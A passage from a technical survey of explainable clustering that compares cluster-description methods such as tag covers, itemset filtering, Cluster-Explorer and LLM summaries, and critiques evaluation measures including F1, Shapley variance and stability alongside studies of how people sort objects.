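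| Dataset | Optimal multi-way tree | K-means, then a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.614 (3 clusters, depth 1) | 0.497 (4 clusters, depth 3) |
| Customer | 0.595 (8 clusters, depth 3) | 0.502 (6 clusters, depth 3) |
| Estate | 0.195 (4 clusters, depth 1) | 0.096 (8 clusters, depth 3) |
| Statlog (vehicle outlines) | 0.107 (3 clusters, depth 1) | 0.071 (8 clusters, depth 3) |

The optimal trees match the labels better on all four datasets, and three of them need only one question. Every method tested scores low on Estate and Statlog, but this isn't necessarily a failure of the clustering. The Estate labels, for example, are three bands of house prices, and grouping homes by similar features won't necessarily reproduce those bands.

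The main drawback is computation time. The method took less than a second on three of the datasets but 25 seconds on Statlog, which has 18 features. If each feature has three bands and a description uses at most three features, the method has about 106,000 candidate descriptions to consider.

### Describing finished clusters with tags

The features used for clustering sometimes can't provide a readable description. In *Towards Practical Explainability with Cluster Descriptors*, Liu, Tyagin and colleagues (2022) cluster Twitter users by who retweets whom, then describe each cluster by the hashtags its members use. A hashtag is a tag, a yes-or-no attribute like an item. They also suggest leaving sensitive attributes out of the clustering and using them as tags afterwards. If those tags clearly distinguish the clusters, the clustering may be flawed.

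Davidson, Gourru and Ravi formulated this task in 2018 as the cluster description problem. Given the clusters and each object's tags, a program must choose a set of tags for each cluster such that:

1. every object has at least one of its own cluster's tags;
2. no tag appears in the descriptions of two clusters;
3. the total number of tags is as small as possible.

Such a description means "has at least one of these tags", whereas an itemset requires all of its items. Suppose one cluster contains three articles, with the tags {football, health}, {football} and {tennis}, and another contains two, with {diet, football} and {diet}. The shortest descriptions are "football or tennis" and "diet". Each is true of every article in its cluster, but "football or tennis" is also true of one of the two articles in the other cluster. This is allowed because the second condition only prevents the two descriptions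 from using the same tag.

An exact description may not exist. If another article with only the tag "diet" joins the first cluster, both descriptions must include that tag, which violates the second condition. Davidson and colleagues proved that even with two clusters, finding any descriptions that meet the conditions is computationally intractable.

They therefore considered a "cover-or-forget" version, which may leave some objects without a matching tag. Sambaturu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this can treat clusters very unequally. With clusters of 900 and 100 objects, for example, a program allowed to ignore 10 per cent of all objects could ignore the whole smaller cluster. Their version sets a minimum number of covered objects for each cluster, so the analyst can limit how many members a cluster's description fails to fit.

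Neither version limits how often a description is true of objects outside its cluster. Liu and colleagues noticed that minimising the number of tags favours very common ones, which reveal little about a particular cluster, so they add a penalty that grows with the popularity of the chosen tags. This penalty depends only on a tag's total number of uses, so it doesn't measure how well the tag separates the clusters. Two tags that each occur on 50 objects get the same penalty, even if one occurs only inside the cluster and the other mostly outside it.

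### Adding a second clause

*Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* (Downey and Ravi, 2025) makes tag descriptions more specific by joining two lists of tags with "and". A description of a group of images might be "a baby or a dog, and a car or a house". Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, while a single list joined by "or" is a disjunctive description. Every member of the group must have at least one tag from each list, and the lists can't share tags. The program finds one list, removes its tags from the data and searches for another.

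Adding a second list can't admit new outsiders, so the description is at least as precise as it was with one list. But the method doesn't require the second list to exclude any outsiders. Downey and Ravi also drop the rule that different clusters must have different tags.

In their experiments, the tags mostly restate the features used for clustering as "below the median" or "above the median". In a dataset of 173 college majors, the solver looked for the shortest list of tags that would cover all 148 majors in the largest cluster. It returned "graduate earnings premium below the median or above the median", which is true of every major in the dataset. In a dataset of films, two of the four clusters received the description "rating below the median or above the median", and the other two both received "gross above the median".

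Downey and Ravi then allowed only the more common tag from each such pair. The description of the second cluster of majors became "total number of graduates above the median". This is true of all 20 members, but about half of the 173 majors must be above the median, so roughly 66 of the 86 majors that fit the description are outside the cluster.

The wording of the tags can also mislead. One feature in the paper is the 25th percentile of graduates' salaries, but the corresponding tag is "number of graduates in major in top 25% of class". The paper then infers that students in the largest cluster generally have higher grades. This seems to misread a salary figure, and no measure of fit between tags and clusters would detect such a mistake.

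### Grouping by one set of features and describing by another

If the clusters are already fixed, the program can't move an object to make a description fit. Descriptive clustering, which Dao, Kuo and colleagues introduced in 2018, forms the clusters and their tag descriptions together. It balances compactness, measured on one set of features, against the number of tags that all members of a cluster share, and produces a Pareto front of partitions for these two scores.

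*ExplainCC* (Herath Mudiyanselage, Adriaens and Tatti, 2026) bases the grouping on a graph instead. A positive link means two objects belong together, and a negative link means they belong apart. A clustering's error is the number of positive links between clusters plus the number of negative links within them. The program builds a tree of questions about the objects' labels, choosing at each step the split that reduces this error the most.

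An example with six objects shows why it matters when the program finds the description. The objects have two equally good clusterings, each with a score of 3 (lower is better), but a tree of labels can describe only one of them. If an analyst clusters first and gets the other one, even the best-fitting tree puts only four of the six objects in the right cluster. The tree's clustering then scores 6, whereas a tree built directly from the links can score 3.

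Building the clusters and the tree together doesn't remove the price of explainability. If a negative link joins two objects with identical labels, no tree can separate them. The tree's cost is then 1, while the cost of an unrestricted clustering is 0, so the ratio of the two has no upper limit.

### Keeping only the clusters that have descriptions

Guilbert, Vrain and Dao (2024), in *Towards Explainable Clustering*, use ordinary clustering algorithms to propose clusters and itemsets to decide which ones to keep. Their method has four steps:

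1. Run one or more clustering algorithms many times, for example k-means with every K from 2 to 15, and collect all the resulting clusters.
2. Remove clusters that break the analyst's requirements, such as a maximum size.
3. For each remaining cluster, use LCM to find closed itemsets that cover at least a chosen share of the members. Remove clusters that have none.
4. Use a constraint solver to choose clusters that together form a partition, and at least one itemset for each. An itemset may not cover more than a chosen share of any other selected cluster.

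The analyst thus limits the two kinds of error separately. For a dataset of countries, Guilbert and colleagues required each itemset to cover at least 90 per cent of its own cluster and at most 50 per cent of any other. They also let the solver leave out up to 15 countries.

| Description | Countries in the cluster | Members who don't fit | Average share of each other cluster that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
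| Europe | 29 | About 2% | About 2% |
| Catholic | 24 | 4% | 11% |
| Small population, north-west | 27 | About 2% | About 4% |
| Oceania | 19 | 5% | 1% |
| Africa | 41 | 5% | 1% |
| Asia, north-east | 39 | 0% | 0% |

The first and third clusters each have a second, slightly longer itemset, and their percentages are averages over both. The errors are small and a reader can understand them. For example, São Tomé is in the cluster described as "Europe". However, the six clusters contain only 179 of the 194 countries, because the solver left out the maximum number allowed.

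Guilbert and colleagues compared their method with descriptive clustering and with k-means followed by a search for frequent tags or itemsets. In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage of its cluster's members that a description misses, and the second is the average percentage of each other cluster that it covers.

| Method | Iris | Countries | Animal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
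| Descriptive clustering, single tags | 0 / 23 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 62 |
| K-means, then single tags | 14 / 27 | 4 / 30 | 10 / 61 |
| K-means, then itemsets | 17 / 14 | 14 / 14 | 13 / 48 |
| Filtered clusters, single tags | 17 / 12 | 3 / 5 | 16 / 11 |
| Filtered clusters, itemsets | 18 / 7 | 3 / 4 | 16 / 11 |

Descriptive clustering requires tags that all members of a cluster share, so its descriptions are true of every member, but the tags also fit many items outside the cluster. For this comparison, Guilbert and colleagues chose the partition with the most shared tags, which probably favours very general tags. Their own method allows more exceptions among the members, and its descriptions fit far fewer outsiders, as they intended.

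The method can only choose from the clusters it receives. One test used two crescents of points, one 80 per cent blue and the other 80 per cent red. The solver could not recover the crescents from candidate clusters produced by k-means, but it recovered them from candidates produced by spectral clustering and described them as "blue" and "red".

Strict limits can also leave no solution. For the iris flowers with K = 3, no partition had itemsets that covered at least half of their own cluster and at most 10 per cent of any other. When the solver could leave out ten flowers, it found such a partition.

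Low error rates don't guarantee a useful description. With itemsets, the animal photographs gave seven clusters with almost no outsiders, but one description has 34 tags, including black, white, brown and grey. The tags describe the species rather than the animal in the photograph. The cluster probably consists of horses, which can have any of these colours, but a reader could easily think that each animal has all four.

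### Searching for short rules with Cluster-Explorer

Cluster-Explorer describes finished clusters from any algorithm. Ofek and Somech (2025), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, look for rules that join a few conditions with "and", and score each rule in three ways:

- coverage, the share of the cluster's members that satisfy the rule;
- separation error, the share of the objects satisfying the rule that are outsiders;
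- conciseness, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

In an example from census data, one cluster contains 373 people. The rule "aged 16 to 48, education level 4 to 13, and not a husband" matches 370 of them and 20 people outside the cluster. Its coverage is 370/373, or 99 per cent, and its separation error is 20/390, or 5 per cent. A shorter rule, "aged 16 to 35 and education level 4 to 13", has 95 per cent coverage and a 4 per cent separation error. Neither rule is better in every respect, so the program reports both.

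Separation error isn't comparable with the outsider percentages in Guilbert and colleagues' results, because it is a percentage of the items a rule covers, not of all outsiders. Suppose a rule fits ten members of a small cluster and ten of 1,000 outsiders. It covers only 1 per cent of the outsiders, but its separation error is 50 per cent because half the items it covers are outsiders.

The program finds rules by itemset mining. It first turns each object into a transaction. For numeric features, the items are nested intervals from several methods of dividing the data. For other features, they include negative conditions such as "not a husband". Within each cluster, the program searches for itemsets that cover at least a chosen share of the members. It then removes those that also cover too many objects outside the cluster and those that another rule beats on the three scores.

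A high minimum coverage keeps the search manageable, because most itemsets fail it early. The program also limits the search to the features that are most useful for predicting cluster labels. This made it about 14 times faster on average, with little effect on the scores.

Ofek and Somech tested it on 98 clusterings from five algorithms and 19 datasets. Each rule could have at most five conditions and needed at least 80 per cent coverage and at most 30 per cent separation error. A combined score averages coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error for the best rule for each cluster.

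| Method | Average combined score |
|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer | 0.84 |
| SkopeRules (rules from many decision trees) | 0.72 |
| Single decision tree | 0.58 |
| Anchors (rules for individual objects) | 0.35 |
| SHAP (importance scores for individual objects) | 0.32 |

Cluster-Explorer searches directly for rules that do well on these three measures, so it has an advantage over methods designed for other purposes. SHAP and Anchors explain single predictions, so Ofek and Somech had to combine these explanations to describe a whole cluster. SkopeRules is a closer comparison, and Cluster-Explorer was also about 12 times faster than SkopeRules.

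The average coverage was 82 per cent and the average separation error about 8 per cent. These figures take the best value for each measure separately, so they may come from different rules for the same cluster. A single rule is likely to make somewhat more errors. The scores were highest for k-means clusters (0.91) and lowest for those from affinity propagation (0.77), which produces less regular shapes. On artificial data with 70 clusters, the average score fell to 0.59.

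In a small study, 12 people with some knowledge of data analysis rated the descriptions from 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.97, SkopeRules 3.70, the decision tree 3.33, and a typical member of the cluster 1.72. The participants saw each rule with its coverage and error rate, so their ratings partly reflect these numbers. They did not have to use the rules to place new objects.

An object may satisfy the rules for two clusters or for none, so the rules do not partition the data, and the original clustering still determines each object's cluster. Cluster-Explorer prints each rule's coverage and error rate, which makes these overlaps and gaps much harder to miss.

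### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe a cluster in ordinary sentences. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays the data as a two-dimensional map. The user draws a line around some points, and the model, GPT-5-mini, explains how they differ from the rest. It writes a short summary and three to five bullet points, in fewer than 200 words.

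They compared three kinds of input:

- summary statistics for the selected points and for the rest, such as means and category counts;
- a random 20 per cent of the rows from each group;
- all the rows.

The descriptions were tested for reliability on four datasets, covering penguins, bank customers, foods and shoppers. They were checked against statistics and charts of the data, and against earlier analyses by people.

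Summary statistics gave the most reliable descriptions. The numbers the model reported from them were the same in repeated trials. It correctly reported that everyone in one group of bank customers had a personal loan. It also reported that 57 per cent of customers without a housing loan had opened a deposit account, compared with 36.6 per cent of customers with a housing loan.

When given only a sample of rows, the model missed the pattern in housing loans entirely. In another case, it gave the value of one variable as −1 when the mean was 0.36, and in one of three trials it left out account balance, one of the most distinctive features. It also tended to use vague phrases such as "much more common". Giving it all the rows produced richer descriptions, but two of the four datasets were too large for the model to process.

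Even with the summary statistics, the model's descriptions had omissions. One group of penguins contained several species, but none of its descriptions from the three inputs included this. The description generated from the statistics referred only to "broad variability".

The check was qualitative, so it shows what kinds of errors occur but not how often. It was also easier to pass with summary statistics, because the model mostly had to repeat the correct numbers it was given. The results apply to one small model, and stronger ones have since appeared.

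An accurate summary of a cluster may not describe its individual members. For one cluster of shoppers, the model's summary gave an average income of about 75,000, compared with 45,000 for everyone else. These averages can be correct even if many members earn less than 45,000, and they don't show whether a new shopper belongs to the cluster. To find out how often such a description fails, the analyst has to turn it into a condition, such as "income above 60,000", and count the members and outsiders that satisfy it.

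## Measuring descriptions and testing them with readers

The descriptions in a strict conceptual clustering make no errors on their own data, so researchers need other measures to compare results. Some score the clusters and others score the descriptions. Only experiments with readers can show whether people can use the descriptions.

### Similarity within and between clusters

Ouali and colleagues score clusters by the similarity of their transactions. The Jaccard similarity of two transactions is the number of items they share divided by the number that at least one of them has:

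s(t, u) = |t ∩ u| / |t ∪ u|.

For example, t2 (A, E, F) and t3 (A, E, G) share two of their four distinct items, so their similarity is 0.5. Intra-cluster similarity is the sum of s(t, u) over all pairs of transactions in the same cluster. Inter-cluster dissimilarity is the sum of 1 − s(t, u) over all pairs in different clusters. Both sums should be as large as possible.

The table gives both totals for the eleven-transaction dataset, along with the average similarity of two transactions in the same cluster.

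| Division | Cluster sizes | Intra-cluster similarity | Inter-cluster dissimilarity | Average within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 11 | 19.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} | 1, 1, 9 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 0.44 |
| {A}, {C}, {B, E, G} | 4, 5, 2 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 0.54 |
| {B}, {C}, {A, E} | 3, 5, 3 | 9.0 | 28.8 | 0.56 |
| Only identical transactions together | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 35.8 | 1.00 |

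Merging two clusters never lowers intra-cluster similarity, because all the old pairs still count and the merger adds new ones. On this measure, therefore, no division scores higher than a single cluster, however mixed that cluster is. Inter-cluster dissimilarity and the average both favour many small clusters. Ouali and colleagues plot the two totals against each other, which at least shows the trade-off. On most of their datasets, minimising diversity gave lower intra-cluster similarity and higher inter-cluster dissimilarity than maximising total length did.

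Ben Hassine and colleagues report only intra-cluster similarity, which they use to compare relaxed patterns with exact closed itemsets and several standard algorithms at K = 30. The last column of the table gives the highest score that 30 clusters of nearly equal size could reach, even if every cluster consisted of identical transactions.

| Dataset | Relaxed patterns | Exact itemsets | K-means | Spectral clustering | Limit for equal clusters |
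|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 3,723 | 278 | 253 | 452 | 292 |
| Soybean | 40,133 | 10,796 | 5,068 | 17,066 | 6,300 |
| Vote | 16,993 | 8,564 | 2,795 | 14,808 | 2,940 |

Lymph has 148 transactions, or about five per cluster if they are split evenly. If no cluster had more than 50 members, each transaction would share its cluster with at most 49 others, making at most 148 × 49 / 2 = 3,626 pairs. No pair adds more than 1 to the score, so a score of 3,723 requires at least one cluster with more than 50 members.

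The scores mostly show that Ben Hassine and colleagues' method produces larger clusters, although they conclude that it produces better clusters than all the others. Their settings also allowed empty clusters, which count towards K and leave more transactions for the remaining clusters. The comparison would be much more informative if it also reported cluster sizes and inter-cluster dissimilarity.

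### Agreement with known classes

In 2026, Ben Hassine and Jabbour switched to the F1 score, which compares clusters with known classes. Each of their datasets has two classes, and they set K = 2. To calculate F1, one class counts as positive and one cluster counts as the prediction of that class. Precision is the share of the cluster's members that are positive, and recall is the share of positive objects that are in the cluster. Then

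F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Dataset | F1 with the 2024 method | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mushroom | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Primary-Tumor | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Soybean | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Vote | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A classifier predicts a named class, but a clustering algorithm only returns groups. Someone has to decide which group counts as the positive prediction, and Ben Hassine and Jabbour don't state how they decided. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative objects, divided as follows:

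| | Positive | Negative | F1 if this cluster counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 200 | 480 | 0.34 |
| Cluster 2 | 300 | 20 | 0.73 |

The same clustering can have an F1 score of 0.34 or 0.73 depending on how its clusters are labeled, and these match the two scores reported for Mushroom. A low F1 score can therefore come from a poor clustering or from a reasonable one with its labels swapped. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which label each cluster gets.

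Even the higher scores are modest. If half the objects are positive, putting everything into one cluster gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. This baseline depends on how common the positive class is, but 0.71 may be only slightly better than no clustering.

Ben Hassine and Jabbour attribute the improvement on Mushroom to the filter, which keeps the largest pattern for each cover. That explanation doesn't work if both runs maximised the total length of the descriptions, because the filter can't change the best total. It only removes candidates, and every grouping is still available with its longest descriptions.

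One possible cause is a tie between partitions. If several have the same best total, the solver may return a different one when its list of candidates changes. Another is that the earlier run used the score from 2024, the number of transactions covered, which can be the same for every strict partition. Swapped labels are a third possibility. Comparing the members of the Mushroom clusters before and after filtering would show whether the grouping changed.

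### Scoring the items in a pattern

Ben Hassine and Jabbour also score how well each pattern represents its cluster. The importance of a pattern P adds up the share of its items that each covered transaction has:

importance(P) = Σ |P ∩ t| / |P|, where t runs over the relaxed cover of P.

For example, with r = 1, the pattern {a, b, c, d} covers four of the eight transactions in the previous example of relaxed patterns. Each of those four has three of the pattern's four items, so the pattern's importance is 4 × 3/4 = 3.

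They then divide the importance among the items with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. An item's Shapley value is how much the importance changes when that item is added to the pattern, averaged over all possible orders of adding the items one at a time. In the example, the four items are interchangeable, so each gets 0.75.

The result can be odd for short patterns. Suppose item a occurs in 60 transactions and item b in 20 others. With r = 1, the pattern {a, b} covers all 80 transactions, but each contains only half of the items, so the pattern's importance is 40. Alone, {a} has importance 60 and {b} has importance 20. Adding b first contributes 20, and adding it second contributes 40 − 60 = −20. The Shapley value of b is the average of these contributions, which is 0, although a quarter of the cluster's members belong to it only because of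 b.

The variance of the Shapley values is meant to show whether a few items dominate the pattern. A low variance means the items contribute about equally. However, the values are measured in transactions, so the variance grows with the square of the dataset's size. Duplicating every transaction would quadruple the variance without changing any description. The variance for one Mushroom pattern is 146,486, and for one Lymph pattern it is 49. Mushroom has about 55 times as many transactions, and dividing its variance by the square of that ratio also gives about 49.

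The printed variance formula divides by the number of items, but the values reported for the two-item patterns fit division by one less than that number. For Vote, the reported variance of 5,724.5 equals 107²/2, so the two items' transaction counts differ by 107. Under the printed formula, the difference would not be a whole number.

Their other measure, Average Cluster Stability, tests what happens to the cluster when an item is removed. For each item, the program removes it from the pattern, finds the new relaxed cover and calculates its overlap with the old one. The overlap is the number of transactions in both covers divided by the number in at least one of them. The stability is the average over all the items:

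stability(P) = (1/|P|) Σₐ |C ∩ Cₐ| / |C ∪ Cₐ|,

where C is the cover of P and Cₐ is the cover after removing item a.

| Dataset | Items in the pattern | Shapley variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 4 | 48.89 | 0.84 |
| Lymph | 13 | 2.22 | 0.95 |
| Mushroom | 5 | 146,486.32 | 0.84 |
| Mushroom | 8 | 27,367.52 | 0.86 |
| Primary-Tumor | 2 | 12.50 | 0.53 |
| Primary-Tumor | 4 | 319.02 | 0.75 |
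| Soybean | 3 | 4,742.43 | 0.70 |
| Soybean | 9 | 6.26 | 0.97 |
| Vote | 2 | 5,724.50 | 0.53 |
| Vote | 3 | 1,196.43 | 0.58 |

The longer pattern is more stable in all five datasets, which Ben Hassine and Jabbour describe as a consistent positive correlation. The pattern with the lower Shapley variance is also more stable in four of the five. But each dataset has only two patterns, so any correlation within it is necessarily perfect, and the evidence amounts to five comparisons.

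### Why longer patterns look more stable

A pattern with two items is a special case. With r = 1, {a, b} covers every transaction that has a or b. Removing b leaves only the transactions with a, and removing a leaves only those with b. If q is the share of the cluster that has both items, the two remaining shares add up to 1 + q, so

stability = (1 + q) / 2.

The lowest possible value is 0.5, when no transaction has both items. The 0.53 reported for Vote means that q is about 0.06, so about 6 per cent of the cluster has both items and the other 94 per cent has exactly one. The same is true of the two-item pattern for Primary-Tumor. A reader who took either pattern for an ordinary itemset would be wrong about almost every member of the cluster.

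When r = 1 and the pattern is longer, with at least three items, however, removing an item never removes a member from the cluster, because a member lacks at most one item of the original pattern and so at most one of the remaining items. The cover can only grow, by adding near misses, which are transactions that lack exactly two items of the original pattern. A near miss is added only when the removed item is one of the two it lacks.

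For a pattern of n items, each near miss therefore gets in for two of the n possible removals. If the near misses are spread evenly over the items, the stability is

1 / (1 + 2M / (n × |C|)),

where M is the number of near misses. Suppose there are as many near misses as members. A pattern of four items then has a stability of 0.67, and one of 13 items has a stability of 0.87. The longer pattern scores higher even though it is no better separated from the other transactions.

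Working backwards from the reported scores gives a rough number of near misses for each cluster, again assuming that they are spread evenly.

| Dataset | Items | Stability | Near misses per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 4 | 0.84 | 38 |
| Lymph | 13 | 0.95 | 34 |
| Mushroom | 5 | 0.84 | 48 |
| Mushroom | 8 | 0.86 | 65 |
| Soybean | 3 | 0.70 | 64 |
| Soybean | 9 | 0.97 | 14 |

On Lymph, nearly all the difference in stability comes from pattern length. On Mushroom, the longer pattern has more near misses but still gets the higher score. The longer pattern seems clearly better separated only on Soybean.

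Ben Hassine and Jabbour take the results as support for choosing larger patterns. High stability is useful because the cluster would change little if the analyst dropped one attribute. But it also means no single item matters much for deciding cluster membership, which is a reason to consider a shorter description. Ben Hassine and Jabbour acknowledge that maximising pattern size doesn't fully capture explanatory quality, and they plan to add other criteria to the ILP model.

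### Recovering planted patterns

Stability scores can't show whether a description is correct, because real datasets rarely come with a known answer. In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting patterns in artificial data. Each dataset represented a single cluster of 500 objects with between 10 and 100 random features. They changed two to four features in 80 per cent of the objects, for example by making them all high or making them rise and fall together. They used twelve patterns, each with ten different numbers of features, to create 120 datasets.

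They tested three methods that analysts often use to interpret finished clusters:

- a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict whether an object is in the cluster, which ranks features by how much the predictions suffer when a feature's values are shuffled;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks features by their part in the combinations that vary most;
- LIME, which fits a simple model around individual objects and returns weighted rules such as "feature at most −0.43".

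The table shows what share of the planted features the random forest and PCA ranked at the top.

| Planted pattern | Random forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two features high | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two features low | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Four features positively correlated | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Two features high and two low | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The random forest found most of the planted features whatever the pattern. PCA was much less reliable and got worse with more irrelevant features. It is strange that PCA failed on low values, since flipping a feature's values doesn't change its variance. The low patterns were probably not exact mirror images of the high ones.

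The random forest and PCA score each feature but don't show which features belong together. The random forest's scores also had no clear cut-off between planted and irrelevant features. LIME returned rules about the right features, but each rule covered only one. For a cluster in which two features were low, it gave a separate rule for each. Connor and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods reliably recovers a complete pattern.

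An itemset joins its conditions, so it can easily express "both features are low" once the analyst has divided the values into bands. Connor and colleagues didn't test itemset mining, however. The planted patterns hold for only 80 per cent of the objects, so an exact itemset would usually miss some of the cluster. An itemset also can't directly state that two features rise and fall together.

### How people sort objects

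Michalski and Stepp found that people sorted strings of beads into groups like those their program formed. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, studied such sorting much more thoroughly. They asked whether people would form family resemblance categories, whose members are generally similar but share no defining attribute.

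The materials for the first experiment were ten drawings of cartoon animals. The animals differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length, with two possible values for each. Writing the values as 1 and 0, the animals were:

| | One family resemblance group | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Best example | 1111 | 0000 |
| Variations | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 |

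Every animal in the left-hand group has at least three of the four values of the best example, so a relaxed pattern of four items with r = 1 covers exactly this group. Sorting by one attribute instead, such as four legs against eight, gives two clusters, each of which a single-item itemset can describe.

If all four attributes count equally, the family resemblance groups score better on similarity. The average number of matches within a group exceeds the average between groups by 3.2, compared with 2.0 when sorting by one attribute. Students at the University of Illinois had to divide the animals into two equal groups in a way that seemed natural or sensible, and all of them sorted by a single attribute.

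Medin and colleagues then tried to encourage family resemblance sorting. They added more attributes, gave each animal unique details, asked participants to use all the information, replaced the drawings with personality descriptions, and had some participants sort from memory.

| Materials | Family resemblance | One attribute | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with six attributes | 1 | 19 | 0 |
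| Animals with four attributes, told to use them all | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Personality descriptions | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Personality descriptions, from memory | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Only two of the 92 participants formed the family resemblance groups. In another experiment, the researchers told 50 people that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups, and 49 of them still sorted by one attribute.

Another version gave each attribute three values but still required two equal groups, which made sorting by one attribute harder. Of 41 participants, 14 still sorted that way, mostly by looking for tiny differences in tail length or in how the legs were drawn. Another 13 started with one attribute and used a combination to place the remaining animals, as in "four legs, or eight legs and a square head". Eight people produced the family resemblance groups, but only one of them described a method similar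 to family resemblance. In *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, Ahn and Medin (1989) later proposed a model in which people first look for a defining feature and use it to create initial categories.

These results suggest that short, exact descriptions model the groups people make for themselves better than relaxed patterns do. People might still understand a rule like "at least three of these four" if someone gave it to them, since forming a category and applying one are different tasks. Many everyday categories also seem to lack defining attributes.

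Background knowledge also changes how people sort. In later experiments, Medin and colleagues found that people would sort by correlated attributes instead of a single one, especially when they could see a causal connection. When the researchers supplied knowledge that linked the attributes, family resemblance sorting became fairly common. The relaxed description of a group of patients might therefore seem arbitrary to some readers but natural to a doctor who knows that one disease causes all four symptoms.

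### Testing descriptions with readers

Ben Hassine and Jabbour prefer larger patterns, but *Balancing the Tradeoff Between Clustering Value and Interpretability* (2019), which also labels clusters by mining frequent patterns, calls longer explanations "generally undesirable" and warns of cognitive overload. Fürnkranz's plausibility ratings don't settle this disagreement, because they didn't measure understanding.

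*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) studied which of several optimal solutions to a combinatorial problem people find easier to interpret. An exploratory study with 73 participants and 1,664 judgements found a significant link between a solution's complexity and people's preferences. The researchers then recruited 87 new participants for a confirmatory study and kept 73 after exclusions. They also used webcams to track where people looked. The solutions were not clusterings, but in conceptual clustering, too, several partitions often tie for the best score. An analyst could use such preferences to choose among them.

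The user study by Ofek and Somech is closer to conceptual clustering, because participants gave the highest ratings to Cluster-Explorer, whose rules came from itemset mining. Participants didn't know which method had produced each description, and they explained their ratings in writing. They praised Cluster-Explorer for covering most of each cluster accurately and for offering several different rules. They criticised SkopeRules for covering too few members and the decision tree for its errors, and generally found the typical members too complex. Participants' ratings put the rule-based methods in the same order as the automatic score for coverage, accuracy and conciseness. This only weakly supports the score, because the comparison involves just three methods and 36 evaluations.

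High ratings don't guarantee understanding, because a person may like a short rule and still apply it wrongly. Accuracy and readability can also conflict. Buchmüller and colleagues considered their most reliable descriptions, which used summary statistics, more technical and less accessible to non-experts.

How a description is presented to readers matters too. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023) used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of text clusters. To reduce their workload, the researchers showed them condensed summaries of the explanations from their own method, and lists of five keywords for two other methods. Such a test measures the quality of the summaries as well as the explanations.

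*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a more demanding task, in which participants wrote phrases to fit descriptions of a language model's features, the internal signals that respond to particular kinds of text. Each participant received three descriptions in ordinary language and three in a structured notation. The two sets described different features, and half the participants started with each format, so that practice wouldn't favour either. The researchers used only features for which both descriptions were accurate, to separate the effect of format from that of errors.

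None of these studies tested people's use of descriptions from a strict itemset partition, but a similar design would work well for one. Participants could see either an exact itemset or a relaxed pattern, then place new objects in the clusters or invent an object that belongs to each. The share of correct answers would measure understanding directly. Giving some participants the closed itemset and others its minimal generator would also test whether a longer description helps or hinders understanding, since both cover the same transactions.

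## What a symbolic description explains and what it leaves out

Readers can understand the descriptions well enough to place every new object correctly and still not know why the program chose those clusters or what the clusters mean. Ben Hassine and Jabbour call conceptual clustering explainable because itemsets provide "transparent, human-understandable explanations of cluster membership". That claim is well founded for the objects in the data, but weaker for most other questions that people expect an explanation to answer.

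### A description that is also the rule

With exact covers, a cluster's description is its membership rule, so by definition it is true of every member and of no other object in the data.

Analysts often describe a k-means cluster by the features with the highest averages at its centroid. *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For Text Embeddings* (2025) counts this as a big advantage of clustering documents by their words, since the highest-weighted words at the centre make a cluster easy to explain. An exact description fits every member of a cluster and nothing outside it, but a list of leading features guarantees neither. If k-means groups t1 to t4 of the eleven-transaction dataset, the leading features are A and E, but t1 lacks E, and six of the seven transactions outside the cluster have E.

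An exact description is also easy to check and dispute. Suppose a lender describes a group of applicants as "under 30, renting, no credit history". A homeowner wrongly recorded as renting can point out the mistake, and anyone can see that the corrected record no longer fits. The lender can also run the three conditions as a query on next year's applicants. If each cluster is described by a centroid instead, correcting one value changes the applicant's distance to every cluster, and the lender has to calculate whether the applicant moves to a different one.

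Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues generally for models that people can interpret from the start. The alternative is to build an opaque model and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first completely, because then nobody would need the first. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which ones.

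A description can agree closely with a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS using race among other features, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Because an imitation can reproduce a model's outputs from different inputs, Rudin would call it a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation. A decision tree fitted to k-means labels is also such a summary, but an exact itemset is not, because there is no other model for it to misrepresent.

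Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At the same rate, a description with three conditions would contain an error in about 3 per cent of cases. A reader can also see what a short rule ignores. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this.

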